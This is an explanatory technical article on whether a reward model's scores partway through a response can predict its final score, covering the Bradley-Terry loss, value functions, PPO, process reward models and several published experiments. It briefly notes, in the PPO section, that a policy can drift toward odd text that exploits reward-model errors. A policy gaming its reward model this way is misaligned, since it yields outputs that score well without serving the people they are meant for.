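# Token-level reward trajectories: can a reward model's intermediate scores be made meaningful?

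## What is a reward model's score partway through a response?

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a number instead of text. It takes in a prompt and a response, and the number estimates how highly human judges would rate the response. Developers normally use only the number at the end of the response, but the model can output one at every earlier point too.

Standard training doesn't use those earlier scores, and they are usually noisy. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a preprint from Meta's AI group, argues that a modified training loss can make each one predict the final score. Judging that claim requires some background on how the scores arise and how developers use them in reinforcement learning.

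### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it draws a special end-of-sequence token. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, the part that chooses the actions is called the policy. When a language model generates responses, the model is the policy and its actions are tokens. A prefix is the prompt plus the response tokens produced so far, and a rollout is one sampled continuation from a prefix to the end of the response. Since sampling is random, two rollouts from the same prefix usually differ.

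No formula can check whether an answer is helpful or polite, so developers collect judgments. Usually, a model writes two responses to a prompt and a labeler marks the better one, producing a preference pair with a chosen and a rejected response. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with individual labels. Nikulkov notes that in newer datasets, a prompted language model often supplies labels alongside human annotators or instead of them.

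### From hidden state to score

The usual starting point for a reward model is a decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most chat models. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At the top of the stack each token position has its own hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers that encodes the text up to that point. In a text generator, one last layer converts the hidden state into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the next-token probabilities follow from those. To build a reward model, developers remove that layer and put a scalar head in its place, which is a linear layer with a single output. If h(k) is the hidden state at position k, the score there is

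r(k) = w · h(k) + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The same w and b serve for every position.

The score at the last token of a complete response is the final score, and the score at any earlier response token is an intermediate score. The example code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the head only to the hidden state at the last real token, so it never computes the intermediate scores. The same model can produce them without any change to its weights, because the network has already computed the other hidden states and applying the head to each takes one small multiplication.

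### What the loss rewards

Training needs a rule that turns scores into a prediction about the labeler's choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strengths are exponentials of the scores, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

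P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the labeler's actual choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's reduces the loss at a rate of about 0.18 per unit in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have a larger effect on training.

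This loss compares the final scores of two responses to the same prompt, and it depends only on the difference between them. Adding 100 to each score in the example leaves the difference at 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The added constant can be different for every prompt, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, states the general result that two reward functions imply identical preference probabilities if they differ only by a function of the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves the same proposition. The loss does fix the scale of the scores, since doubling the difference from 1.5 to 3.0 would raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.95.

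A score of 6 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another therefore do not show that the first response is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifted its reward model's output so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift does not remove the offsets between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models as tools for selecting responses across prompts, sorts common uses by whether the offset affects them. The offset does not affect picking the best of several responses to one prompt, or comparing two policies on the same prompts with the same scorer. It matters when pooling responses from many prompts and keeping the top-scoring fraction, because a shift in one prompt's scores changes which responses are kept.

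The same limit applies to intermediate scores. It makes sense to compare the midpoint scores of two responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley-Terry loss gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

### One pass, a whole trajectory

A transformer moves information between positions through a mechanism called attention. A decoder-only model applies a causal mask, which blocks attention from each position to later ones. A text generator needs this mask because it has to predict the next token without access to it, and a reward model built from a text generator keeps the mask. The hidden state at token k, and so the score at token k, depends only on the prompt and the response tokens up to and including k.

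One pass of the network over a complete response therefore yields the score of every prefix. Without the mask, later text would affect earlier scores, and scoring a prefix without that influence would need a separate pass. The mask also means that two responses which share their first 40 tokens share their first 40 scores, apart from rounding error, however differently they end. Each score depends only on the text up to that point, which Nikulkov points out is the information that a prediction of the final score from a prefix should use.

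An intermediate score at token k is not the score of a response that ends there. If the response ended at token k, an end-of-sequence token would follow, and the reward model would give its final score at that token. At token k, the response might still continue.

The sequence of scores from the first response token to the last is the reward trajectory, and the change in score from one token to the next is an increment. Take the prompt "What is seven times eight?" and a response of five tokens, with scores invented for the illustration:

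| Token | Score | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | (first score) |
| is | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 56 | 1.9 | +1.8 |
| . | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| end of sequence | 2.3 | +0.5 |

The first score and the four increments add up to the final score: 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 2.3. This always holds because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the final score. Nikulkov assigns an empty response a score of 0, which makes the first score an increment too. That first increment includes the prompt's arbitrary constant, so adding 100 to every score in the table would change 0.4 to 100.4 and leave the other four increments unchanged.

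The increments in the table are only as informative as the intermediate scores they are computed from. The arithmetic alone doesn't show that they measure what each token contributed, or that "56" deserves most of the credit, because the cancellation works for any five numbers, including random ones. If the score at "is" had been 7.0, the increment at "is" would have been +6.6 and the next one −5.1, and the total would still have been 2.3.

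### Values, advantages and labels

In reinforcement learning, the standard measure of an unfinished attempt's prospects is the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. Lambert's *Lecture 3* maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The reward arrives once, at the end, so the value of a prefix is the average final score over the ways the policy might continue it.

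If the policy continues the prefix "It is" with "56" nine times in ten, for a final score of 2.3, and with "54" one time in ten, for a final score of −1.7, the value of the prefix is 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × (−1.7) = 1.9. The same prefix would have a lower value under a policy that was worse at multiplication, so a value always belongs to a particular policy. In practice there are too many continuations to list, so the direct way to estimate a value is to sample rollouts and average their final scores. The reward model in the table gave this prefix a score of 0.1, which does not contradict the value of 1.9, because ordinary training does not require the two to match.

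The advantage of a token is the expected final reward after the token minus the value of the prefix before it. It measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Here "56" has an advantage of 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, and "54" has an advantage of −1.7 − 1.9 = −3.6. Weighted by their probabilities, the two sum to zero, as advantages always do. The correct token has only a small advantage because the policy would probably have produced it anyway. Appending a token leads to exactly one new prefix, so the advantage is also the value after the token minus the value before it. An increment is the same subtraction using raw scores instead of values.

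Models that score text also differ in their training labels. An outcome label applies to a whole response, such as "preferred" or "correct". A step label applies to one step inside a response, such as a line of a calculation. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution and not only its end, and developers usually train it on step labels. Lambert describes a common version in which each step is labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, and the loss applies only at the token that ends the step. The two kinds of label can conflict, as when two mistakes in a solution cancel out and the outcome is correct but two steps are incorrect. Outcome labels take much less work to produce, because a program can often check a final answer, while a person or a strong model has to go through every line to produce step labels.

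### How PPO uses two scoring models

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. In each round the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each complete response a final score. A separate value model, itself a large language model with a scalar head, predicts the eventual reward at every token. In the simplest version, described by Lambert, a token's estimated advantage is the reward the response went on to receive minus the value model's prediction at that token. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It clips each update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, there is no incentive to move it further. A penalty on divergence from a frozen copy of the original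 policy discourages the policy from drifting towards odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. A squared-error loss trains the value model to predict the rewards more accurately. Some rival algorithms, such as GRPO, drop the value model to save memory, and in their usual form they give every token in a response the same advantage. PPO can give tokens different advantages, but it requires four large models: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* initialized the value model with the reward model's weights, then trained it to predict the final reward at every token, although the reward model had been trained to give a score only at the last token.

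## Why are intermediate scores from ordinary reward models noisy?

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the final scores of the two responses in a pair. A reward model that ranks complete responses well therefore has a low loss regardless of its scores at earlier tokens. Those earlier scores are useful only to the extent that what the model learns from scoring complete responses generalizes to partial ones.

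### What the loss leaves free

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends on the final score, which depends on the hidden state at the last token, which in turn depends on earlier tokens through attention. Training therefore affects how the network processes the middle of a response. Suppose labelers dislike wrong dates, and a 200-token response has a wrong date at token 30. To score the response correctly, the network has to carry information about the date from token 30 to token 200.

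That information need not appear in the score at token 30. Attention in each layer combines outputs from the layer below, so the last token's final hidden state can use what the lower layers computed at token 30, but not the top layer's output there. The loss therefore doesn't depend on that output, which the scalar head converts into the intermediate score. The output still changes during training because every position uses the same weights, but only as a side effect of improving the score at the last token.

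*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this argument by proving that a reward model fitted to complete responses with the Bradley-Terry loss may assign any value to a prefix. The final score is the sum of one contribution per token, so for a five-token response the data constrain only the total and leave four of the five contributions free. In the paper's extreme example, a model gives every prefix a score of 0 and every complete response its proper score, so its trajectory is flat until the last token. This model has the same loss as any other model with the same final scores.

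The theorem shows which intermediate scores the loss permits, but training may not produce all of them. The theorem assumes that each prefix's score can take any value, independently of the others. A real network computes all its scores with the same weights, so it can't set them independently, and a head that has learned to recognize a good response at the last token may partly recognize one earlier. Finding out how noisy the intermediate scores are therefore requires measuring them.

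### Untrained head or missing information?

The noise could have two causes. The hidden state halfway through a response might contain a good summary of how the response is going, but the scalar head does not decode it because the head was trained only on hidden states at the last token. Or the hidden state might contain no such summary, because the network can compute the overall assessment at the last position, where attention has access to the whole response. Training a new head, which has only a few thousand weights, would take little compute and could fix the first problem, but the second would require further training of the network itself.

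A probe could distinguish between the two. A researcher would freeze the reward model, collect its hidden states at the midpoints of many responses, and train a new linear head to predict from them which response the labeler preferred. High accuracy on held-out pairs would mean that the hidden states already contained the information. Accuracy near 50% would mean that no linear head could recover it from the top layer, although lower layers might still contain it.

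Nikulkov's experiments do not include a probe, but his PPO runs give an indirect hint. A value model that starts from an ordinary reward model needs about 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. At his batch size of 1,024, that is roughly 20,000 to 30,000 responses, fewer than the reward model was trained on. The value model may adapt this quickly because the reward model already contained much of the relevant information. However, PPO updated all of the value model's weights, not only its head, so the extra training could also have created the information.

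### Two ways to score half a response

There are two natural ways to score a prefix, and they measure different things. The intermediate score, as defined earlier, is the output at token k of a longer response. The other method is to cut the response at token k, add an end-of-sequence token, and take the output there. We can call this a closed score, since it treats the response as finished.

In the earlier multiplication example, the prefix "It is" had a high expected final reward because the policy would probably continue with "56". But "It is" is useless as a finished answer, so a good reward model should give it a low closed score. Any response that builds up to its answer has this problem, because its closed scores should stay low until the answer appears, however likely the policy is to produce it.

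The closed score has the advantage of applying the scalar head to the kind of token it was fitted on. The input is still unusual, because most responses in preference data do not stop in the middle of a sentence. In a decoder-only model, cutting the response without adding an end token gives the same result as the intermediate score, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. Descriptions of experiments often leave out whether the text had an end token, and some tokenizers add one automatically, so it can be hard to tell which of the two scores was reported.

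Lambert's readings of an off-the-shelf reward model have this ambiguity. In the Interconnects post *Why reward models are key for alignment*, apparently from early 2024, he used a model he does not name to score longer and longer pieces of one sentence, from "I" to "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?" "I love to" scored 2.17, and adding "walk" lowered the score to −0.39. Two words later, "dog" raised it to 2.31. The version ending at "what do you" had the highest score, 2.38, while the complete sentence scored 1.30. Over the eleven steps, the score moved up and down by a total of 12.9 points and ended 0.05 below where it began.

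A good prediction should move sharply when a decisive token arrives, such as "54" in a response to the multiplication question, so large jumps alone don't prove that the scores are noisy. But "walk" and "what" don't determine the quality of Lambert's sentence, so the jumps at those words are more likely to be noise. This example covers only one sentence and one model, and Lambert expected the leading companies to have much better reward models.

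He also mentions that developers who train with PPO commonly give much less weight to truncated responses, because the rewards for incomplete responses vary wildly. A response that reaches the length limit stops without an end-of-sequence token, so its final score is really an intermediate score. The policy would then learn from a score that reward-model training never constrained.

### How often the midpoint ranks a pair correctly

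Nikulkov measures the noise across many responses with middle-token accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs where the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score at the halfway point. Each halfway point depends on the response's own length, so the two scores can come from different token positions. Both are intermediate scores, taken without adding an end token. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

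He trained his baseline models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out for testing. He built them from two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the model names, the number before the B is the size in billions of weights. The table also gives the mean squared change in score from one token to the next.

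| Base model | Final-token accuracy | Middle-token accuracy | Mean squared change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 5.35 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 3.91 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 8.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 |

In models with up to 8B parameters, midpoint scores are close to useless for ranking, even when the model ranks complete responses correctly nine times in ten. The scores also fluctuate widely between tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the root-mean-square change is about 3.0 points per token, and a gap that large between two complete responses gives the higher-scoring one a 95% chance of beating the other.

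The small differences among these models probably mean little. With about 8,000 test pairs, the standard error from sampling is roughly half a percentage point, but training adds more variation. Nikulkov reports the Llama baseline's middle-token accuracy twice, as 51.1% and 53.4%, with a final-token accuracy of 92.6% both times. He also trained the baseline on each of three preference datasets and tested it on all three, and its middle-token accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 53.8%.

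The two largest models' intermediate scores contain some information about the eventual preference, since 60.1% is far too high to be chance on a test set of this size. These models still misrank four pairs in ten at the midpoint, compared with about one in fifteen at the end. A plausible explanation for the better-than-chance accuracy is that the weights are shared across positions, and larger models may represent the quality of a response more similarly at every position, which would let the head work at positions where it wasn't trained. Besides being larger, these two models probably went through twice as many updates on the same data, because Nikulkov used an effective batch size of 16 for them and a batch size of 32 for models up to 8B.

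The same base models reach much higher middle-token accuracy on the same data when the loss also covers earlier positions. The main reason for the shortfall therefore can't be that the first half of a response doesn't reveal which response is better, though that could explain some of it.

### Methods that use partial scores anyway

Several papers from around 2024 report improvements from methods that apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished responses. If partial scores were pure noise, some of these methods should not work.

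The clearest case is speculative rejection, a form of Best-of-N sampling that uses less compute. Best-of-N generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest final score, so most of the computation goes to responses it discards. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), the method starts with a batch that would exceed the GPU's memory if every response were completed. Each time the memory is nearly full, it scores all the partial responses, discards a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, and continues with the rest. The reward model's input is the prompt and the partial response, and the paper does not specify whether an end token follows.

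They illustrate the idea with a request for help hacking into a bank account. One response began with a refusal and scored 2.92 when partly written and 8.19 when complete. Another began to explain how hackers work and scored −1.88 and −0.50 at the same points. They also generated 1,000 responses to a single prompt and scored them at token 256 with a 7B reward model. The partial and final scores were positively correlated. Discarding every response with a lower partial score than the one that finished with the highest score would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. This is a best case, because nobody knows the best response's partial score in advance.

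The results of the full method are stronger evidence that partial scores are meaningful. On one GPU, it reached final scores for which Best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred its responses to those of Best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons on average across three policies, slightly more than the 63% for Best-of-3840. If partial scores were meaningless, each round would discard responses at random, and the method should do little better than Best-of-120, the largest batch that one GPU could complete at once.

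This seems to conflict with Nikulkov's results for models of similar size, but even a weak signal can help this kind of search considerably. If midpoint and final scores followed a joint normal distribution, ranking 60% of pairs correctly would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31. Keeping the half of the batch with the higher partial scores would then raise the average final score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the method can repeat this several times. At 52%, the correlation would be only about 0.06 and the gain per round about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which seems too small to explain the savings.

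The two experiments also differ in ways that could make partial scores look better in the search setting. Sun and colleagues used different reward models, and their cut-off depended on memory or was fixed at 256 tokens, which may be well past the middle of a short response. A response that ends before the cut-off has identical partial and final scores, so including such responses raises the correlation. If their software added an end token, they were measuring closed scores. They note that reward models normally learn from complete responses, and suggest that training one to predict the expected score of the completed response would make their method more accurate.

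ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, uses partial scores to choose every token. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, ARGS appends each of the policy's most likely next tokens to the prefix and scores the result with the reward model. It adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability and usually picks the token with the highest total. The choice depends on small score differences between prefixes that are identical except for the last token, so ARGS should be more vulnerable to noise than a search that discards the worst half of a large batch.

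Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with unguided sampling and with their own variant, which also trains the reward model on prefixes. They scored the outputs with a separate reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was −0.11 for unguided sampling, 1.57 for ARGS and 2.36 for their variant. For a set of general instructions, the averages were −0.18, 0.01 and 0.21, with standard errors of about 0.1.

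The gain on summaries suggests that the partial scores were informative, but part of it may come from how tokens were chosen. ARGS as tested always picked the top-scoring token, while the unguided baseline sampled at random, and avoiding unlikely tokens can improve a summary even without a reward model. The translation experiment has a fairer baseline that always takes the most likely token. ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.7 without guidance and 33.2 for the variant trained on prefixes. The uncertainty on each figure is about 3.5 points, so the experiment shows no benefit from ARGS and no clear harm.

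They also tested their theorem by comparing a reward model with human judgment on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs to a quarter of their length, ten to half and ten to three-quarters, and left ten complete. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair, and the researchers dropped the ties. The reward model agreed with them on 50% of the pairs cut to a quarter, 43% of those cut to half, 50% of those cut to three-quarters and 80% of the complete ones. The pattern matches Nikulkov's, but with at most ten pairs per length, changing one answer would shift a percentage by at least ten points.

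The cause of the failure may also be different in the summarization experiments, which build on a DeBERTa-type reward model. This model has no causal mask and computes its score from a marker at the beginning of the text, so scoring a prefix requires cutting the response and running the model on what remains. The head is then always applied at the position it was trained on, so any noise must come from the unfamiliar truncated input rather than from an untrained head.

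Reward redistribution, or RED, comes closest to using a reward trajectory as Nikulkov defines it. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous journal submission, applies the scalar head of an ordinary reward model at every position of the full response. During PPO, each token's reward is the change in score from the previous token, which replaces the single reward at the end. With LLaMA-7B as the policy on a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 preferred the RED-trained model to the model before reinforcement learning in 59.5% of comparisons, against 33.5% for ordinary PPO. With LLaMA3-8B, RED won more often than ordinary PPO (44.5% against 38.0%) but also lost more often (31.5% against 25.5%), leaving almost no net gain. Twenty survey participants chose RED's answers on the same dataset 42.0% of the time and ordinary PPO's 23.5%.

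These results are little evidence of whether the intermediate scores are accurate, because RED can work with inaccurate ones. If each token's reward is the change in score when it is added, the rewards from token t onward add up to the final score minus the score of the prefix before t. That prefix score is the same for every candidate token at t, so subtracting it doesn't change how the candidates rank. The submission includes a proof that the optimal policy stays the same, and notes that a redistribution need not be optimal to be useful.

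RED's gains with LLaMA-7B are mild evidence that the scores contained something useful, since uninformative scores would still add random variation to the rewards and slow learning. But the gains could also come from a change in how PPO trained. The RED policy moved further from its starting point than the ordinary PPO policy did, and in these experiments the models that moved further generally had higher rewards and more wins.

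## What should an intermediate score mean?

To reduce the noise in intermediate scores, researchers need a target for the scores to match. Ordinary preference data has no labels for unfinished responses, so researchers have to decide what an intermediate score should mean, and their choices differ.

### Three candidate meanings

An intermediate score could measure how good the text would be if it stopped there, which is what a closed score is meant to estimate. It could measure whether everything so far is correct. Or it could predict the average final reward over the ways a policy might continue the text.

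Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050, and a small model is writing the response. These invented prefixes show how the three meanings come apart:

| Response so far | Good if it stopped here? | Correct so far? | Expected final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add them in order: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10," | No | Yes | Low |
| "Pair the numbers from the two ends. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 100," | No | No | High |
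| "The sum is 5,050." | Yes | Yes | Medium |

Every addition in the top row is right, but 96 remain, and a model that gets 98% of additions right would get them all right only about 14% of the time. The middle row gives the wrong sum for each pair, which should be 101. If the model usually checks its claim against a pair such as 1 and 100, it will notice the mistake and still reach 5,050. The bottom row is already a good answer, but if the model tends to add a muddled proof, which labelers dislike, its expected final reward is lower than the reward for stopping there.

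Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) formally define correctness so far in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. A prefix that contains a logical error is erroneous, and so is any extension of it. A score with this meaning can fall but never recover. In the pairing example, it would stay low even after the model had written 101 and then 5,050, although Jia and colleagues treat self-correcting reasoning as a separate case.

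Correctness is also hard to define after the first error. As Nikulkov says, a later step can apply the right method to wrong numbers, or reach the right number by a wrong method. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, deal with this by predicting only the position of the first wrong step. They also note that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that judge steps and for models that predict eventual success.

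### The expected final reward as a definition

Nikulkov chooses the prediction of the final reward. In his notation, x is the prompt, y is the complete response and y_0..k is the response up to token k. The definition is

r(x, y_0..k) = E[r(x, y) | x, y_0..k]

The right-hand side is the value of the prefix: the average final score over the policy's continuations.

The definition determines how scores should behave from one token to the next. Averaging the next score over the possible next tokens gives

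E[r(x, y_0..k+1) | x, y_0..k] = E[ E[r(x, y) | x, y_0..k+1] | x, y_0..k ] = E[r(x, y) | x, y_0..k] = r(x, y_0..k)

The first step applies the definition to the longer prefix. The second holds because averaging the final rewards separately for each next token, then averaging those results weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is the same as averaging over all continuations at once. The last step applies the definition again. So the next score equals the present one on average. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. If we expected the policy's next token to raise the score, the present score would be too low.

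Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, derive the same condition for a classifier that reads a text, such as a film review, one token at a time and predicts its label. They note that this condition is a form of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

A short calculation shows how far each token should move the score. Let p be the probability of the token, V₁ the value after it, and V₂ the average value after the alternatives. The value beforehand is pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂, so the increment is

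V₁ − [pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂] = (1 − p)(V₁ − V₂)

This change in score is the token's advantage, and in the multiplication example it is again 0.4 for "56" and −3.6 for "54". A token that the policy was almost certain to choose barely moves the score, because the expected final reward already accounted for it. An unlikely synonym also barely moves the score, because it leaves the expected final reward unchanged.

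The increment equals the advantage only if all the reward arrives at the end. Some versions of PPO penalize drift from the original policy by subtracting from the reward at each token, so not all the reward arrives at the end. Nikulkov puts the penalty in the loss instead, partly so that his reward model can serve as a value model.

The formula also applies to the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov reports that his trained models' scores often jump there, and explains that until that token, the response could still add correct or incorrect information. This justifies a large jump only if the policy might well have continued and continuing would have led to a clearly different reward.

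The martingale property also limits how much a trajectory can fluctuate. A martingale's increments are uncorrelated, so the expected squared gap between an intermediate score and the final score equals the expected sum of the squared increments in between. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B reward model had a mean squared change of 9.18 per token. If its scores were true expectations, the mean squared gap to the final score would be about 900 for 200-token responses, averaged over all positions. Nikulkov measured 13.6. Most of the movement in that model's scores must therefore cancel out, as would be expected of noise but not of successive good predictions.

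### A worked tree

For example, a policy might begin its response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the final reward is 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. After B, the final reward is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The score after A should be 0.75 × 4 = 3, and the score after B should be 0.5 × 2 = 1. The score before the first token is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

| Response | Probability | Score at start, after first token, at end | Increments |
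|---|---|---|---|
| A, ending at 4 | 0.375 | 2, 3, 4 | +1, +1 |
| A, ending at 0 | 0.125 | 2, 3, 0 | +1, −3 |
| B, ending at 2 | 0.25 | 2, 1, 2 | −1, +1 |
| B, ending at 0 | 0.25 | 2, 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The increments average zero at every point. After A, for example, the next change is +1 three times in four and −3 one time in four. Token A has an increment of +1 even in the response that ends at 0, because it was the better choice given what the policy usually does next. The bad result therefore counts only against the later tokens.

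If the policy changes so that A leads to a reward of 4 only a quarter of the time, and all else stays the same, the score after A falls from 3 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, although A's text is unchanged. The score at the start also falls to 1, and choosing A over B no longer affects the expected reward. Neither a closed score for A nor a judgment of whether A is correct would change.

The two tokens now have equal scores but different possibilities, since only A can lead to a reward of 4. That could matter if further training will make the policy better at finding high-reward continuations. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average with

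(1/η) ln E[e^(η × final reward)]

where the expectation is over continuations by a fixed reference policy. The formula comes from training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If η is close to 0, the result is close to the ordinary average, while a large η moves it towards the best possible outcome. With η = 1 and the changed policy as the reference, A scores 2.67 and B scores 1.43. This target still depends on a policy, but the policy does not change during training.

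### What the expectation inherits

The expected final reward depends on whose continuations it averages over. When a reward model learns from a fixed dataset, the average is over the continuations in that dataset, which may come from several models. A token can then change the score by providing evidence about which model is writing. If weaker models make more spelling mistakes, a harmless misspelling should lower the expected final reward, because it makes a weak continuation more likely.

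Selecting the data also changes the expectation. Suppose a policy solves a problem one time in five, and researchers keep equal numbers of its right and wrong solutions. A model that fits those solutions perfectly will predict a 50% chance of success at the start, when the policy's real chance is 20%. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict eventual correctness from every prefix, and balances the data in this way among other adjustments. The paper therefore describes the model's output as a score for telling good prefixes from bad ones rather than a strictly calibrated probability.

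The policy changes during reinforcement learning, so a prediction that was right at the start can become wrong, as it did for token A. Gao and colleagues therefore update their model on recent rollouts. Nikulkov argues that this change does little harm in practice, because a reward model he left unchanged still worked as PPO's value model.

The definition also inherits the reward model's mistakes. Ideally an intermediate score would predict R(x, y), the true quality of the complete response, but preference data doesn't include it, so Nikulkov uses the reward model's own final score, r(x, y), instead. The two targets agree if the reward model's errors average zero over the continuations of every prefix, which is a strong assumption. If the model overrates long responses, an opening such as "Here are ten reasons" should raise the intermediate score, because it makes a long response likely.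 The intermediate score would then accurately predict the final score, but the final score would be too high. A reward model that gave every response the same score would satisfy the definition perfectly, with a flat trajectory. This is much less of a problem in math when a program can check the final answer, because the target is then an observed result.

### Expected success is not step correctness

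Most of the evidence on how much the choice of meaning matters comes from research on math problems. To avoid the cost of human step labels, many developers estimate the labels from rollouts. They cut a solution off after a step, have a model complete it several times, and measure how often it reaches the right answer. This frequency estimates the model's chance of success from that step, but developers have often used it to label the step as correct or incorrect.

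In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) tested this practice. They trained process reward models on step labels from three sources: rollouts, a 72B language model acting as judge, and human annotators. For the rollout labels, they generated eight completions from each step and counted the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. They then used each model to pick the best of eight solutions, and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

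| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy of the chosen solution | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Rollout labels produced the best model for choosing solutions and the worst for finding errors. The differences in the accuracy column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, slightly better than all three models. The gap in finding errors is much larger, even though the human-labeled dataset was less than a third of the size.

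The results by difficulty suggest why. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, the rollout-trained model had a higher F1 than the human-trained one, 74.0 against 68.2. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 against 44.3, and it reported errors in 46% of fully correct solutions, compared with 14% for the human-trained model. A policy that can solve nearly every easy problem will usually fail only after a real error, so a step's expected success nearly matches its correctness. On hard problems, the policy often fails even after a correct step, so low expected success may not indicate an error.

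Evidence on how best to combine step scores supports the same conclusion. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score predicts the same final result, multiplying counts the same risk many times, and the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

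Part of the problem is sampling noise. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) keeps the probability of success as its target and treats the number of successful rollouts as a noisy observation of it. More rollouts would reduce this noise, but the score would still estimate the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. If a step is labeled correct whenever at least one rollout succeeds, more rollouts can even make the labels worse. For example, if a policy repairs a certain error 10% of the time, the wrong step will be labeled correct 57% of the time with eight rollouts and almost always with 64.

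Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that stronger models do not solve the problem either. When they compared rollout labels from seven Qwen models with human labels, accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and the 32B model did worse than a 1.5B model specialized in math. They then used a language model to find rollouts that reached the right answer by revising the step in question, and counted those as failures. For labels from a general-purpose 7B model, this raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.69, so repaired errors explain a good deal of the disagreement with human labels.

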